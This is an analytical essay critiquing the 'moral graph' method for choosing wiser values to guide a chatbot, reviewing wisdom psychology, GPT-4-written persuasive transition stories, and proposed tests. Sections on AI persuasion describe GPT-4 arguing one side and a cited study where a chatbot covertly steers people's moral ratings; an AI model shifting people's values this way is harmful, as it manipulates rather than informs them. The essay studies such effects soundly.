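Readers might recognize wisdom in a transition story even if the story is too thin to teach them a moral lesson. Checking this requires measuring both how wise people think someone is and how wise that person is by some other standard. Psychologists have often measured each but have seldom brought the two together. *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate's review of the field, describes two lines of research that have advanced separately, one on how ordinary people picture wisdom and the other on how wise judgment works.

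### Scoring wisdom

The first psychological research program on wisdom began in Berlin in the 1980s under Paul Baltes, according to *Looking Beyond Linear*. In the Berlin paradigm, which Baltes developed with Ursula Staudinger and others, participants think aloud about a difficult life problem. For example, people looking back on their lives sometimes realize that they have not achieved what they once wanted to. What could a person in that situation consider and do? Trained raters read a transcript of the answer and score it on five criteria:

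- knowledge of human nature and how lives develop
- knowledge of strategies for dealing with life's problems
- awareness of how a person's age and circumstances affect the problem
- acceptance that people and cultures have different values
- recognition that life is uncertain, and an ability to cope with this

In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) gave this task to 94 people in the Austrian province of Carinthia. Ten trained students, two for each criterion, scored the answers from 1 to 7. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.72 for strategies but only at 0.47 for age and circumstances. The total of all ten ratings was more reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). Agreement was higher in earlier studies, and the researchers suspect that middle-aged academics make better raters than students. So even raters with training and a manual,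 which participants in the moral graph trial did not have, can disagree quite a lot about how wise an answer is.

*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) defines wise reasoning more narrowly, as recognizing the limits of your knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, expecting that things may change, and looking for a compromise. Participants answer questions about most of these on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure the expectation of change, judges count the different outcomes each participant foresees.

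In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to agree on a common definition. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt, 2020) reports that the researchers settled on a model with a moral and a cognitive part. The follow-up, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, calls these parts moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition. Metacognition is thinking about your own thinking. The perspectival kind includes knowing what you don't know, adapting to the context, and balancing different viewpoints and interests, according to *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026). Progress-Focused's summary, *A common model of wisdom* (2020), describes the moral part as balancing your own interests with those of others, pursuing the truth, and caring about humanity as a whole. These aspirations are so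 broad that a parent could share them all and favor either discipline or curiosity.

Several questionnaires roughly ask people how wise they are, with statements like "I am good at identifying subtle emotions within myself". This takes much less work, but wise people tend to notice their own faults, so they may give themselves lower scores than overconfident people do. In earlier research that Glück and colleagues cite, scores on one questionnaire correlated at 0.26 with a tendency to deceive oneself.

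The measures also correlate weakly with one another. In the Carinthian sample, the correlations between Berlin scores and three popular questionnaires ranged from 0.23 to 0.30. The answer to whether ordinary people recognize wisdom may therefore depend on which measure researchers choose.

### Whom do people call wise?

Glück and colleagues used Carinthian newspapers and radio to ask people to nominate someone they knew who was particularly wise. They received 82 nominations, excluding self-nominations, and 47 of the nominees agreed to take part. These nominees averaged 3.17 out of 7 on the Berlin task, compared with 2.62 for 47 other Carinthians of similar age and gender. If scores follow a bell curve, a random nominee would outscore a random member of the comparison group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

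This is some evidence that people can recognize wisdom, but the nominators may also have been impressed by education. Thirty-eight percent of the nominees had a university degree, compared with 9% of the comparison group. Once the researchers adjusted for education and vocabulary, the difference on the Berlin task was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.057), although the differences on the questionnaires hardly changed. Some nominators also knew their nominee much better than other nominators did. Still, most had presumably seen the person deal with real problems, which readers of a transition story can't do.

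The researchers were surprised that several people nominated as wise had been close to Jörg Haider, the province's governor and a well-known right-wing nationalist, who had recently died in a car crash. They would never have considered Haider or his associates wise, and they began to wonder whether they were projecting their own politics onto wisdom, and whether everyone does.

### What people expect a wise person to value

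Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019), in *Wisdom and value orientations*, investigated this in four studies, which come closer to the moral graph than most wisdom research because they concern values. In one, 187 people read short portraits of people with different values and rated how much each resembled them. They then imagined an ideally wise person and answered as that person would. For each value, the researchers compared people who cared about it less than the median participant with those who cared about it more. A score of 0 means that a value is of average importance to someone:

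| Value | Low group: self | Low group: wise person | High group: self | High group: wise person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring for one's own group) | 0.17 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Universalism (caring for everyone and for nature) | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Achievement | −1.16 | −1.72 | 0.41 | −1.02 |
| Power | −1.83 | −1.99 | −0.33 | −1.32 |

People who cared relatively little about others still expected a wise person to care a lot, and people who wanted success expected a wise person not to want it. So people don't just use "wise" to mean "like me", which supports the moral graph's assumption that a participant can judge a value wiser than the one she prefers.

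They did project to some extent, though. The two groups' own scores for benevolence differ by 1.05 points, and their scores for the wise person still differ by 0.45, so about 43% of the gap carries over. For universalism, it is 70%. (Dividing people by an imprecise score exaggerates how much the groups really differ, so the true shares are probably higher.)

Another of the studies compared 160 students by political orientation. Left-wing students gave the wisest person they could think of a score of 1.14 for concern with equality and justice, while right-wing students gave theirs 0. But both groups rated the wise person higher than themselves on this value and on tradition. Only 23 students were right-wing, too few for their differences to be statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it would help explain why some Republicans and Democrats in the moral graph trial agreed on a wiser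 value.

People can also agree because they share a picture of the wise person, even when nobody has learned anything. Participants expected a wise person to value self-direction, including the freedom to develop one's own ideas, and to care little about achievement. Curiosity is close to self-direction, and the discipline card lists the sense of achievement. If Americans have a similar picture, they might expect wise people to value curiosity and so answer that the narrator became wiser, without considering what discipline was for.

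To test whether this popular picture is accurate, Glück and colleagues compared the Carinthian participants' values with their scores on six measures of wisdom. Scores on two questionnaires correlated significantly with five or six of the ten values, mostly as you would expect from the popular picture. Scores on the Berlin measure didn't correlate significantly with any. The researchers think each measure partly reflects its creators' idea of wisdom, so people who score high on a questionnaire with items about compassion will naturally turn out to be benevolent.

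They suggest that people's consistent beliefs about wise individuals may be better evidence than these correlations, and that agreement with popular belief could be a sign that a measure is valid. This may be a sensible way to develop a questionnaire, but if psychologists validate their measures against popular opinion about wisdom, high scores on those measures can't show that popular opinion is right.

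### Twelve countries

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, had about 2,650 people compare ten individuals, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old and the participant. Everyone except the participant had a name and a short description, such as a teacher who educates 12-year-olds about local history and literature. Participants imagined these people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. They judged who would be more likely to do each of 19 things, such as think logically or care for others' feelings, and then rated how wise each person was.

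The answers formed two dimensions, which were similar in all eight cultural regions the researchers compared. The first, reflective orientation, covers thinking before acting, using logic and experience, and controlling one's emotions. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers humility and attention to feelings and other people's perspectives. Wisdom ratings correlated at 0.47 with reflective orientation and 0.23 with socio-emotional awareness.

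When two people seemed equally reflective, participants usually judged the more caring one slightly less wise. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they thought the teacher was more caring and about equally reflective. Care added to perceived wisdom only in people who already seemed highly reflective. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people may admire someone who gives indiscriminately but are unlikely to consider that person wise.

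The samples were not representative, and several consisted of students. Participants also tended to give the same person high marks on both dimensions (the correlation was 0.69), perhaps because a good overall impression influenced all their answers. The main limitation here is that these individuals were invented, so nobody could check whether the scientist was wiser than the teacher. People in different places may share an idea of wisdom without being able to identify it. The researchers also didn't ask which values are wiser, so we can't tell from their results whether people elsewhere would agree with the American verdicts.

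### Wise, rational or reasonable?

People's judgments may also depend on the word used in the question. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, found that laypeople associate "rational" with maximizing one's preferences in the abstract, and "reasonable" with paying attention to the social context. The two standards led people to different conclusions in experiments with North Americans and with Pakistani bankers and street merchants. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* later also showed that laypeople systematically distinguish between kinds of sound judgment.

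If a narrator gives up a well-paid job to look after her father, some readers may find her choice reasonable but not rational, and it isn't obvious which standard they would use to judge whether she became wiser. In the twelve-country study, perceived wisdom depended more on logic and self-control than on care for others, which suggests that "wise" is not just a synonym for "reasonable". Klingefjord and colleagues could test how much their choice of word matters by asking some participants whether the narrator became more reasonable, or more rational, rather than wiser, and seeing which arrows change.

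### Other people's problems

People reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Grossmann and Kross named this Solomon's paradox, after the king who was famous for his advice but made disastrous decisions in his own life. In their first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their own partner had cheated or that a friend's partner had. Those who thought about the friend scored about one standard deviation higher on wise reasoning.

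In two further experiments, with 120 students and 469 adults, some participants distanced themselves from their own problem by thinking about it in the third person, using their own name ("Why is she feeling this way?"). They reasoned more wisely than those who used "I", and about as wisely as people who were thinking about someone else's problem. Adults over 60 showed the same gap as adults under 40 between how wisely they reasoned about their own problems and about other people's.

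The true effect is probably much smaller than in the first experiment. In *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023) combined 20 samples from the United States, Britain and China and estimated the difference at 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). At that size, someone reasoning about another person's problem would outscore someone reasoning about their own 59% of the time.

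Samples of under 100 people showed about twice the effect of larger ones, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Lin and colleagues did not test for this publication bias because they had only six studies. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* (2022) replicated the paradox with 399 participants and offers another possible explanation for the shrinking effect, which is that newer studies ask more questions and studies with more questions find smaller effects. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026), the advantage of thinking about others looked stronger among American than Chinese participants, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

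The way the researchers scored wisdom may also have contributed. They counted looking for a compromise as wise, so a student who would simply leave an unfaithful partner lost points. But leaving may be the right decision, and recommending compromise to a friend may be easier than accepting it yourself.

The paradox gives the moral graph some support, because participants judge a stranger's change of values rather than their own. But the software picks stories close to the participant's own card, so a father who has just told the chatbot how much discipline means to him may read about someone who gives it up, and he won't be detached. He knows more about discipline than other readers, but may reason about it less wisely. This complicates the idea of giving special attention to votes from people who hold the old value. Asking him to describe his own experience with discipline in the third person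 before he reads the story might give him some distance while still letting him use what he knows.

A transition story also gives little opportunity for wise reasoning. In these experiments, people showed wisdom by recognizing that things could turn out in several ways and that they lacked information. In the story about discipline and curiosity, things have already turned out well, nobody disagrees, and the narrator explains what the story means.

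### From wise people to wise values

Suppose two mothers have sons who won't do their homework. Both talk to the teacher, try to see the problem from their son's side, admit that they could be wrong and expect to change their approach as he gets older. One then sets a strict routine, and the other tries to make her son curious. They could get the same score on the Berlin task or for wise reasoning, because both measures assess how well people think about a problem. We couldn't tell from either score which mother's value is wiser, which is the comparison the moral graph is built on.

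People who answer that question firmly might even score lower on the Berlin criteria. Glück and colleagues give an example of a good answer about differing values, in which the speaker says that nobody is ever simply "right" in such conflicts. A participant who thinks this way might often answer "not sure" when comparing values. If the software discards pairs with too many such answers, the wisest people by the Berlin standard could have the least influence on the arrows.

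Lapsley (2025), in *The Moral Purpose of Higher Education*, distinguishes two similar abilities that he thinks universities should teach. One is Taylor's strong evaluation, applied to aims and ways of life. The other is the practical wisdom to cope with conflict, bad luck and evil once you have good aims. Psychologists mostly measure something like the second, but the moral graph depends on the first.

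Judgments of people and of values can also conflict. In the twelve-country study, emotional control was one of the traits that best predicted who seemed wise, which might favor a disciplined narrator. In the Austrian studies, people expected a wise person to value self-direction much more than achievement, which might favor curiosity. From these results alone, you could predict either verdict on the homework story.

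*The Complex Relations Between Wisdom and Significant Life Learning* reports a study that is closer to the moral graph in that it used real people's descriptions of real changes. Raters read what 475 people had written about important things they had learned in life and judged whether this learning involved wisdom. However, the raters assessed each account by itself and did not compare an old value with a new one, so they could have found wisdom in two people who had learned opposite lessons.

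A direct test would have participants do the Berlin task and then judge transition stories, to see whether high scorers draw different arrows from everyone else. If they do, the majority may be missing something. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because high and low scorers may share the same popular picture of a wise person. The test should also use several contexts for each pair of values. *Wisdom reconsidered* (2025) presents evidence that wisdom is a process that varies with the situation, not a fixed trait, which fits the moral graph's practice of attaching a context to every arrow. A participant who understands this should sometimes reverse her verdict when the context changes, while one who relies on a stereotype will keep choosing the same value.

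The people in these studies were also rating human beings, whereas the values cards describe what ChatGPT should do. Johnson and colleagues discuss how to train AI systems to reason wisely and test whether they do. For the moral graph, it matters just as much whether ordinary people apply the same standards to a chatbot as to a person. They may admire a doctor's calm because staying calm is difficult, but find the same calm unremarkable in a chatbot. To find out, researchers could show participants two replies to the parent's message, one written from the discipline card and one from the curiosity card, and ask which is wiser. They would tell half of the participants that a chatbot wrote both replies, and the other half that a family counselor did.

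## How much of the verdict comes from the story participants read?

Before each wisdom judgment in the 2023 trial, participants read a story that GPT-4 wrote to make the change from one value to the other look like a gain. A participant who agrees that the new value is wiser may have understood something about the two values, or may just have found the story convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's susceptibility to model bias "an obvious drawback". They want more research on how far participants can be "swayed one way or another by a convincing story".

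### How GPT-4 builds a story

Once GPT-4 has paired two related values, it answers a series of questions about them and turns the answers into a first-person story. Its notes for the story about discipline and curiosity come down to this:

| Question | GPT-4's answer, shortened |
|---|---|
| What were both values really about? | Achievement and personal growth |
| What was clarified about the first value? | Curiosity can drive both more powerfully than discipline alone |
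| How did "examples of discipline" change? | Curious people are inspiring too, and often achieve great things |
| How did "strategies for instilling discipline" change? | It is better to guide people towards their passions |
| How did "sense of achievement" change? | Following your curiosity can be more fulfilling than forcing yourself to keep to a routine |

The first question presupposes that the two values share a purpose, and the second presupposes that the change clarified something. None of the questions is about what the narrator might lose, or when discipline would work better. This design makes sense if the aim is to illustrate a wisdom upgrade, but it means GPT-4 argues for the change before anyone judges it.

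GPT-4 added some of the argument itself, such as the point about personal growth, which doesn't appear on the discipline card. The notes compare curiosity with "discipline alone", so a person might still need both, but in the finished story there was "no need for discipline or force". Participants see the cards and the story but not the notes, so they can't tell that the story drops this qualification.

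The story also repeats items from the cards. The narrator follows role models and strives for achievement, as on the discipline card, and then his or her eyes light up, the first item on the curiosity card. If readers check the story against the cards, the two will match because GPT-4 worked from the cards.

### What else could produce a yes?

Each story makes the case for only one direction, so participants' agreement with it tells us little, even if their verdict is right. They are in a similar position to a juror who has heard only the prosecution.

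Some yes answers may reflect acquiescence, survey researchers' term for people's tendency to accept what a question proposes, especially when they are tired or unsure. In the trial, answering no also meant contradicting a narrator who had just explained what they had learned from their own life. The median participant finished the whole process, including the interview, in 15 minutes, and so can't have given the three stories much thought.

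Stories can also influence readers by absorbing them. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read about a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who became more absorbed in the story held beliefs that fitted it better and found fewer false notes in it. It made little difference whether the story was presented as fact or fiction, so participants in the trial might be influenced even if they knew that the narrator was invented. But a transition story is only about 110 words long, which limits how much it can absorb readers as well as how much it can teach them.

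Even a careful reader who resists all this might answer yes, because this narrator is worn out before the change and thriving after it, whether or not curiosity would be wiser for other people.

The most serious possibility is that GPT-4's leanings determine the direction of the arrows, because GPT-4 picks the changes that participants read about. If readers accept most well-told stories, the graph will mainly record which changes GPT-4 picked, and the judgments of the 500 Americans will add little.

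According to *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024), the language models tested share a leaning towards avoiding harm and being fair, which persists when researchers tell them to answer as different people. Their answers about authority vary more. A model with these leanings may more readily write about someone who gives up strictness for gentleness than about someone who does the reverse.

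These leanings can also affect tasks that seem unrelated to values. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates when a donation to a good cause depended on whether the estimate fell above or below a threshold. Every model tested gave estimates that were influenced by its values. Neither study examined story writing, but writing a story gives a model much more freedom than estimating a number.

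### How persuasive are current models?

GPT-4 wrote the stories in 2023, and models have since become very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a neutral chat about something non-political:

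| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The fourth experiment measured behavior. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7.

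We can't use these numbers to estimate how much a transition story sways its readers. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A transition story, by contrast, is a single short text with hardly any checkable facts. Still, matching some of the best debaters in the world with messages of about 55 words is impressive.

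Two other results from these experiments are more relevant to the moral graph. First, participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If people can't spot false claims about policy, they may also miss a false claim about what discipline is "really about", which is harder to check.

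The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The moral graph records answers given right after reading, when a story's influence is probably strongest. Showing participants the same two cards months later, without the story, would reveal how many still thought curiosity was wiser.

Chatbots can change moral views too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot asks people why they rated an event as they did, then offers a few considerations that favor a higher or lower rating. Its instructions fix the direction in advance but forbid it to tell people openly to change their rating, so the conversation would look a lot like deliberation to them.

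### In defense of the stories

Giving people reasons is different from manipulating them. Members of a citizens' assembly often change their minds after hearing new arguments, and few people would call the members' first reactions more trustworthy. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to this kind of deliberation because participants see the reasoning behind a proposed upgrade before they vote. In the survey after the trial, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values.

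The comparison is partly fair, but an assembly normally hears from both sides. It is also unclear how much the narrator's reasons matter. In the experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received advice, with or without an argument, before considering whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their judgments in both cases. Some readers of a transition story may similarly adopt the narrator's conclusion without weighing the reasons for it.

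Participants could decline to call a move between values a gain, and they seem to have done so for the move from curiosity to a healthy family environment, where they saw neither value as better. If they had read a story that presented this move as a gain, their refusal would be the best evidence from the trial that readers judge the values themselves rather than the story. But Klingefjord and colleagues publish neither a story nor vote counts for this pair, and GPT-4 may have written a less persuasive story for it.

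The last defense of the stories is that participants would find it harder to judge the cards alone. A card lists what to attend to, but not how its value relates to another one. Without a story, many participants would probably choose the value they prefer. However, the Meaning Alignment Institute's original plan didn't mention stories.

A future trial could give a random half of the participants only the cards, without the stories. If that half leans the same way as the others but answers "not sure" more often, the stories mainly help people understand the comparison. If it doesn't lean either way, the verdict comes from the stories.

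### Why low disagreement doesn't settle it

The Meaning Alignment Institute found it promising that participants rarely disagreed about the direction of an arrow. But two groups of readers could cast the same votes for different reasons. In one group, people compare the values carefully, and 80% conclude that curiosity is wiser than discipline. In the other, people pay little attention to the values, and 80% answer yes to any well-told story. The arrow would pass the same filters in both cases.

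The groups differ only in how they would respond to a reversed story, in which the narrator moves from curiosity to discipline. Perhaps 10% of the first group would say that this narrator became wiser, while 80% of the second group would again say so.

Results in between would be informative too. Suppose participants are randomly split in half, and 80% of one half say yes to the original story while 60% of the other half say yes to the reversed one. These add up to 140%, so if the halves are alike, at least 40% of participants would say yes to both stories. Those participants could be right about both narrators, but their answers don't support an arrow in either direction.

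### Four tests

Each of these tests would help to separate judgments about values from reactions to stories:

| Test | Result that supports the verdicts | Result that suggests the story is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the same pair in reverse | Few readers say yes to the reversed story | About as many say yes to it as to the original |
| Write stories for random pairs | Readers mostly see a parallel concern or no gain | Readers say yes about as often as they do for the usual pairs |
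| Show rival stories side by side | Most readers favor the same value as before | Readers split evenly, or say that both narrators became wiser |
| Use real biographies in both directions | Readers favor the same value as before | The preference for one direction disappears |

The reversed story is the easiest to add. Survey researchers often deal with acquiescence similarly, by wording half their statements in the opposite direction. A trial with as many votes as the first could assign 750 to original stories and 750 to reversed ones, and estimate the average difference to within about 5 percentage points. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 60% on a single arrow would take about 80 readers in each direction.

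A poor response to the reversed stories could also mean that GPT-4 wrote them badly. If GPT-4 is biased towards gentle values, its stories about learning discipline may be less vivid. To check this, researchers could ask people who haven't seen the cards to rate the writing, or have people who care deeply about discipline write the reversed stories.

Researchers would also need to know how often people change their answers for no particular reason. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants repeatedly decided which of two patients should get a kidney, and some pairs came up again with the patients' positions switched and their features in a different order. Repeating a few transition stories in the same direction would provide a similar baseline.

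The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that more advanced AI systems will one day propose new arrows for people to check, but only if an AI can't produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. Drawing two of the 85 values at random and asking a model for a story about moving from one to the other would test whether current models can already produce such reasoning. Participants would again need the option of calling the new value a parallel concern.

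Showing rival stories side by side would let participants apply Taylor's requirement that there be no equally plausible account of the reverse change. A participant could see that one narrator escaped exhaustion and the other learned to persist, and ask which matters when a boy won't do his homework. The order of the stories should vary, in case people favor the last one they read.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope to eventually use real biographies, which would show how changes turn out when nobody has arranged the ending. But people who are pleased with a change are probably more likely to talk about it, so researchers would have to seek out those who changed back. They should keep the original wording, because using a language model to tidy up the accounts could reintroduce its bias. Readers may agree less about real lives just because they are messier, so researchers should compare real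 accounts of moving towards curiosity with real accounts of moving away from it, not with invented stories.

Neither publication about the trial reports any of these tests, and the later persuasion experiments don't use transition stories. But the October report calls the two pairs it dropped over disagreement "bidirectional edges". This may mean only that some readers thought the narrator had become less wise, but it could also mean that the software wrote stories in both directions for some pairs. In that case, the data the institute has released may contain a small reversed-story test that nobody has analyzed. The same data might show how often participants answered yes across all the stories, including those that never became edges.

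A follow-up project on the funding platform Manifund was due to produce an open dataset, a model trained on it and a paper within about four to six months. Any new round of the process could include the reversed-story test with almost no extra work, by choosing the direction of each story at random.

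## Does "wiser" measure anything beyond popularity?

Klingefjord and colleagues reject choosing values by popularity, but each edge in their graph records a majority's judgment that one value is wiser than another. A critic can therefore say that the method still decides by vote, only on comparisons between values rather than on the values themselves.

### Three things a vote could measure

Suppose that 300 of 500 parents live by discipline and 60 by curiosity, but 400 of the 500 think someone who moves from discipline to curiosity becomes wiser. This comparison is popular even though curiosity isn't, and at least 200 of the parents who accept it must live by discipline themselves. The 400 could still be wrong, since the comparison's correctness depends on whether curiosity really clarifies or balances what mattered about discipline.

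The graph depends on how many people accept each comparison between values. It does not rank values by how many people hold them, so the critic is mistaken if that is the charge. To defend the graph, you have to argue that acceptance is evidence of correctness, and that requires a fact about which value is wiser that does not depend on the votes.

You could say that "wiser" just means "what people judge to be wiser". The verdicts could then never be mistaken, but we would learn only what people think. Klingefjord and colleagues can't accept this definition, because they want the method to produce better values as more people take part, and they complain that voting drifts towards average opinion. Both points assume that values can be better or worse than average opinion takes them to be. Edelman and colleagues write that the graph can identify "the wisest values of a collective", but they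 leave it unclear whether these are the wisest values that anyone in the group holds or the ones the group considers wisest.

The definition of "wiser" supplies a standard independent of popularity. Curiosity is wiser than discipline for a father if, once he has learned to choose by curiosity, he no longer needs discipline. Whether he later falls back on discipline does not depend on how people vote. The trial did not follow anyone's life afterwards, so its evidence on this point is indirect.

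### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

To test whether the graph brings out expertise, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model search the interviews for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It found 60 conversations, which produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%). The researchers treated this as an expert value and tracked its rank as more votes came in. The value rose to the top under PageRank, which passes support along the arrows, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

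This confirms that the graph can order values differently from a simple count. It is much weaker evidence that the graph's order is better, since shuffling the values at random would also produce a different order.

One value can't establish a pattern either. People expressed 19 other values in the other 47 or so conversations, and the researchers don't report whether those rose or fell. If expertise is why "Informed Autonomy" rose, all 20 values should do better under PageRank, on average, than the values of people without this experience.

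"Informed Autonomy" was also popular to begin with. About 13 people with relevant experience arrived at it, while the average value in the trial had only about six authors in total. Stories involving a common value get more readers, so the arrows around it may reach the required number of votes sooner. The value could have climbed for this reason alone. We don't know how common it was among people who had never considered an abortion. If 22% of them chose it too, people with relevant experience were no more likely to choose it than people without.

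The direct votes measure popularity imperfectly. They presumably come from a step in which participants saw six values from other people and picked the ones they thought wise to apply. The software drew these six from the 12 newest values and the 12 with the highest share of votes so far, so a value that did well early had more chances to collect votes later. Participants picked values from a different case about as often (38.3%) as values from the case they were discussing (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations, though people who approve of anything that sounds good would produce the same numbers.

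People who have faced a hard choice don't always reach the same conclusion about it. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card, who would once have had an abortion herself, plausibly counts as an expert by this definition. Her value lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. The researchers chose the most common value among the 60 conversations to represent expertise, so they settled the experts' disagreement by popularity.

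### What did the 89% accept?

The 89% agreement in the survey after the trial is ambiguous because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in three ways. In the main text, participants found their own value fairly placed; in an appendix, they endorsed the winning value; and in the abstract, they thought the whole graph was fair. Only the appendix's version is a judgment about which value is wiser. The main text is probably the most reliable, since it also describes what participants saw and what they had to answer.

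On that reading, the figure is relevant to whether people would put up with a chatbot trained on the graph, but it isn't evidence that each arrow points to the wiser value.

Even the appendix's version would be hard to interpret. Some participants may have agreed because they recognized a better value, and others because they didn't want to contradict the majority. To tell these motives apart, researchers could show a random half of the participants their own value and its neighbors without revealing how anyone voted, and ask which is wiser. If far fewer people then favored the official winner, much of the original agreement was deference to the majority.

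### Agreement between Republicans and Democrats

The Meaning Alignment Institute found its cases of agreement across party lines by searching its data for a Republican and a Democrat who voted for different values but both judged the same third value wiser than the one they voted for. The institute doesn't say in the text how many cases it found.

A search like this finds agreement very easily, because one Republican and one Democrat are enough. Suppose that three Republicans judge the move from A to C, and each has only a 30% chance of answering yes. Three Democrats judge the move from B to C, and each has a 70% chance. The probability that at least one person on each side says yes is

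(1 − 0.7³) × (1 − 0.3³) ≈ 64%

So the search would succeed about two times out of three, even though Republicans mostly reject the move.

The share of each party that accepted each arrow would be more informative. The institute calls its graph a "bridging result", meaning one that brings opposing groups together, but it did not prioritize arrows that both parties supported. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans vote, and 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans accept an arrow, 65% accept it overall. The simple majority rule would add that arrow to the graph even though most Republicans did not accept it.

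If the agreement between parties is real, it is evidence that participants weren't simply backing their own side. They could still have agreed because Americans of both parties like the same things.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Majorities can be wrong about plain facts too. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method for finding the truth when they are. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

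For example, the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is large and famous. McCoy told Knowledge at Wharton that when the researchers asked MIT students whether Philadelphia is the capital, only 33% correctly answered no. The students had predicted that 23% would. The method selects "no" because that answer was 10 points more common than predicted.

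A simple model explains why this works. Imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people think so, and if it isn't, 60% still think so. People know these two figures but not which world they live in, and they start out considering both worlds equally likely. Each person then treats their own opinion as a clue:

| | Probability that Philadelphia is the capital | Predicted share of "yes" |
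|---|---|---|
| Someone who thinks "yes" | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% |
| Someone who thinks "no" | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% |

In the world where Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people answer yes, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% ≈ 73%. Fewer people answer yes than predicted, so the method picks "no". In the world where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% answer yes and the average prediction is about 77%, so the method picks "yes". It is right in both cases, although most people answer yes in each.

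Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art prices are the most interesting case for the moral graph. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 artwork was expensive, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that most art is cheap, and a vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. If 500 Americans share the assumption that gentle people are wise, a vote on transition stories will count it 500 times.

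Results on future events are less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the method with majority voting on American sports and elections:

| Predictions | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
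| 110 election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| The same races, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Each difference amounts to a few games or races, so some may be luck. The method seems to help when the people answering know the subject, but not when they merely think they do. It also may not suit AI judges. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which studies how to combine answers from language models, proves that under its assumptions the surprisingly popular answer does worse on average than a simple majority.

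### Would this work for wisdom judgments?

The method would be easy to add to the moral graph. After each story, participants would also predict how many others will say that the narrator became wiser. If 80% say yes but the average prediction was 90%, the method selects "no", even though only 20% chose it. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single questions to rankings of several options. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) adapts it to voters who each rank only some of the options, much as participants in the trial each judged only three stories.

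Sometimes the 20% in the minority would be right. A mother who once liked the idea of curiosity, and then watched her son give up everything that bored him, knows something other readers don't, and she expects most of them to disagree with her. The people who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania were in the same position.

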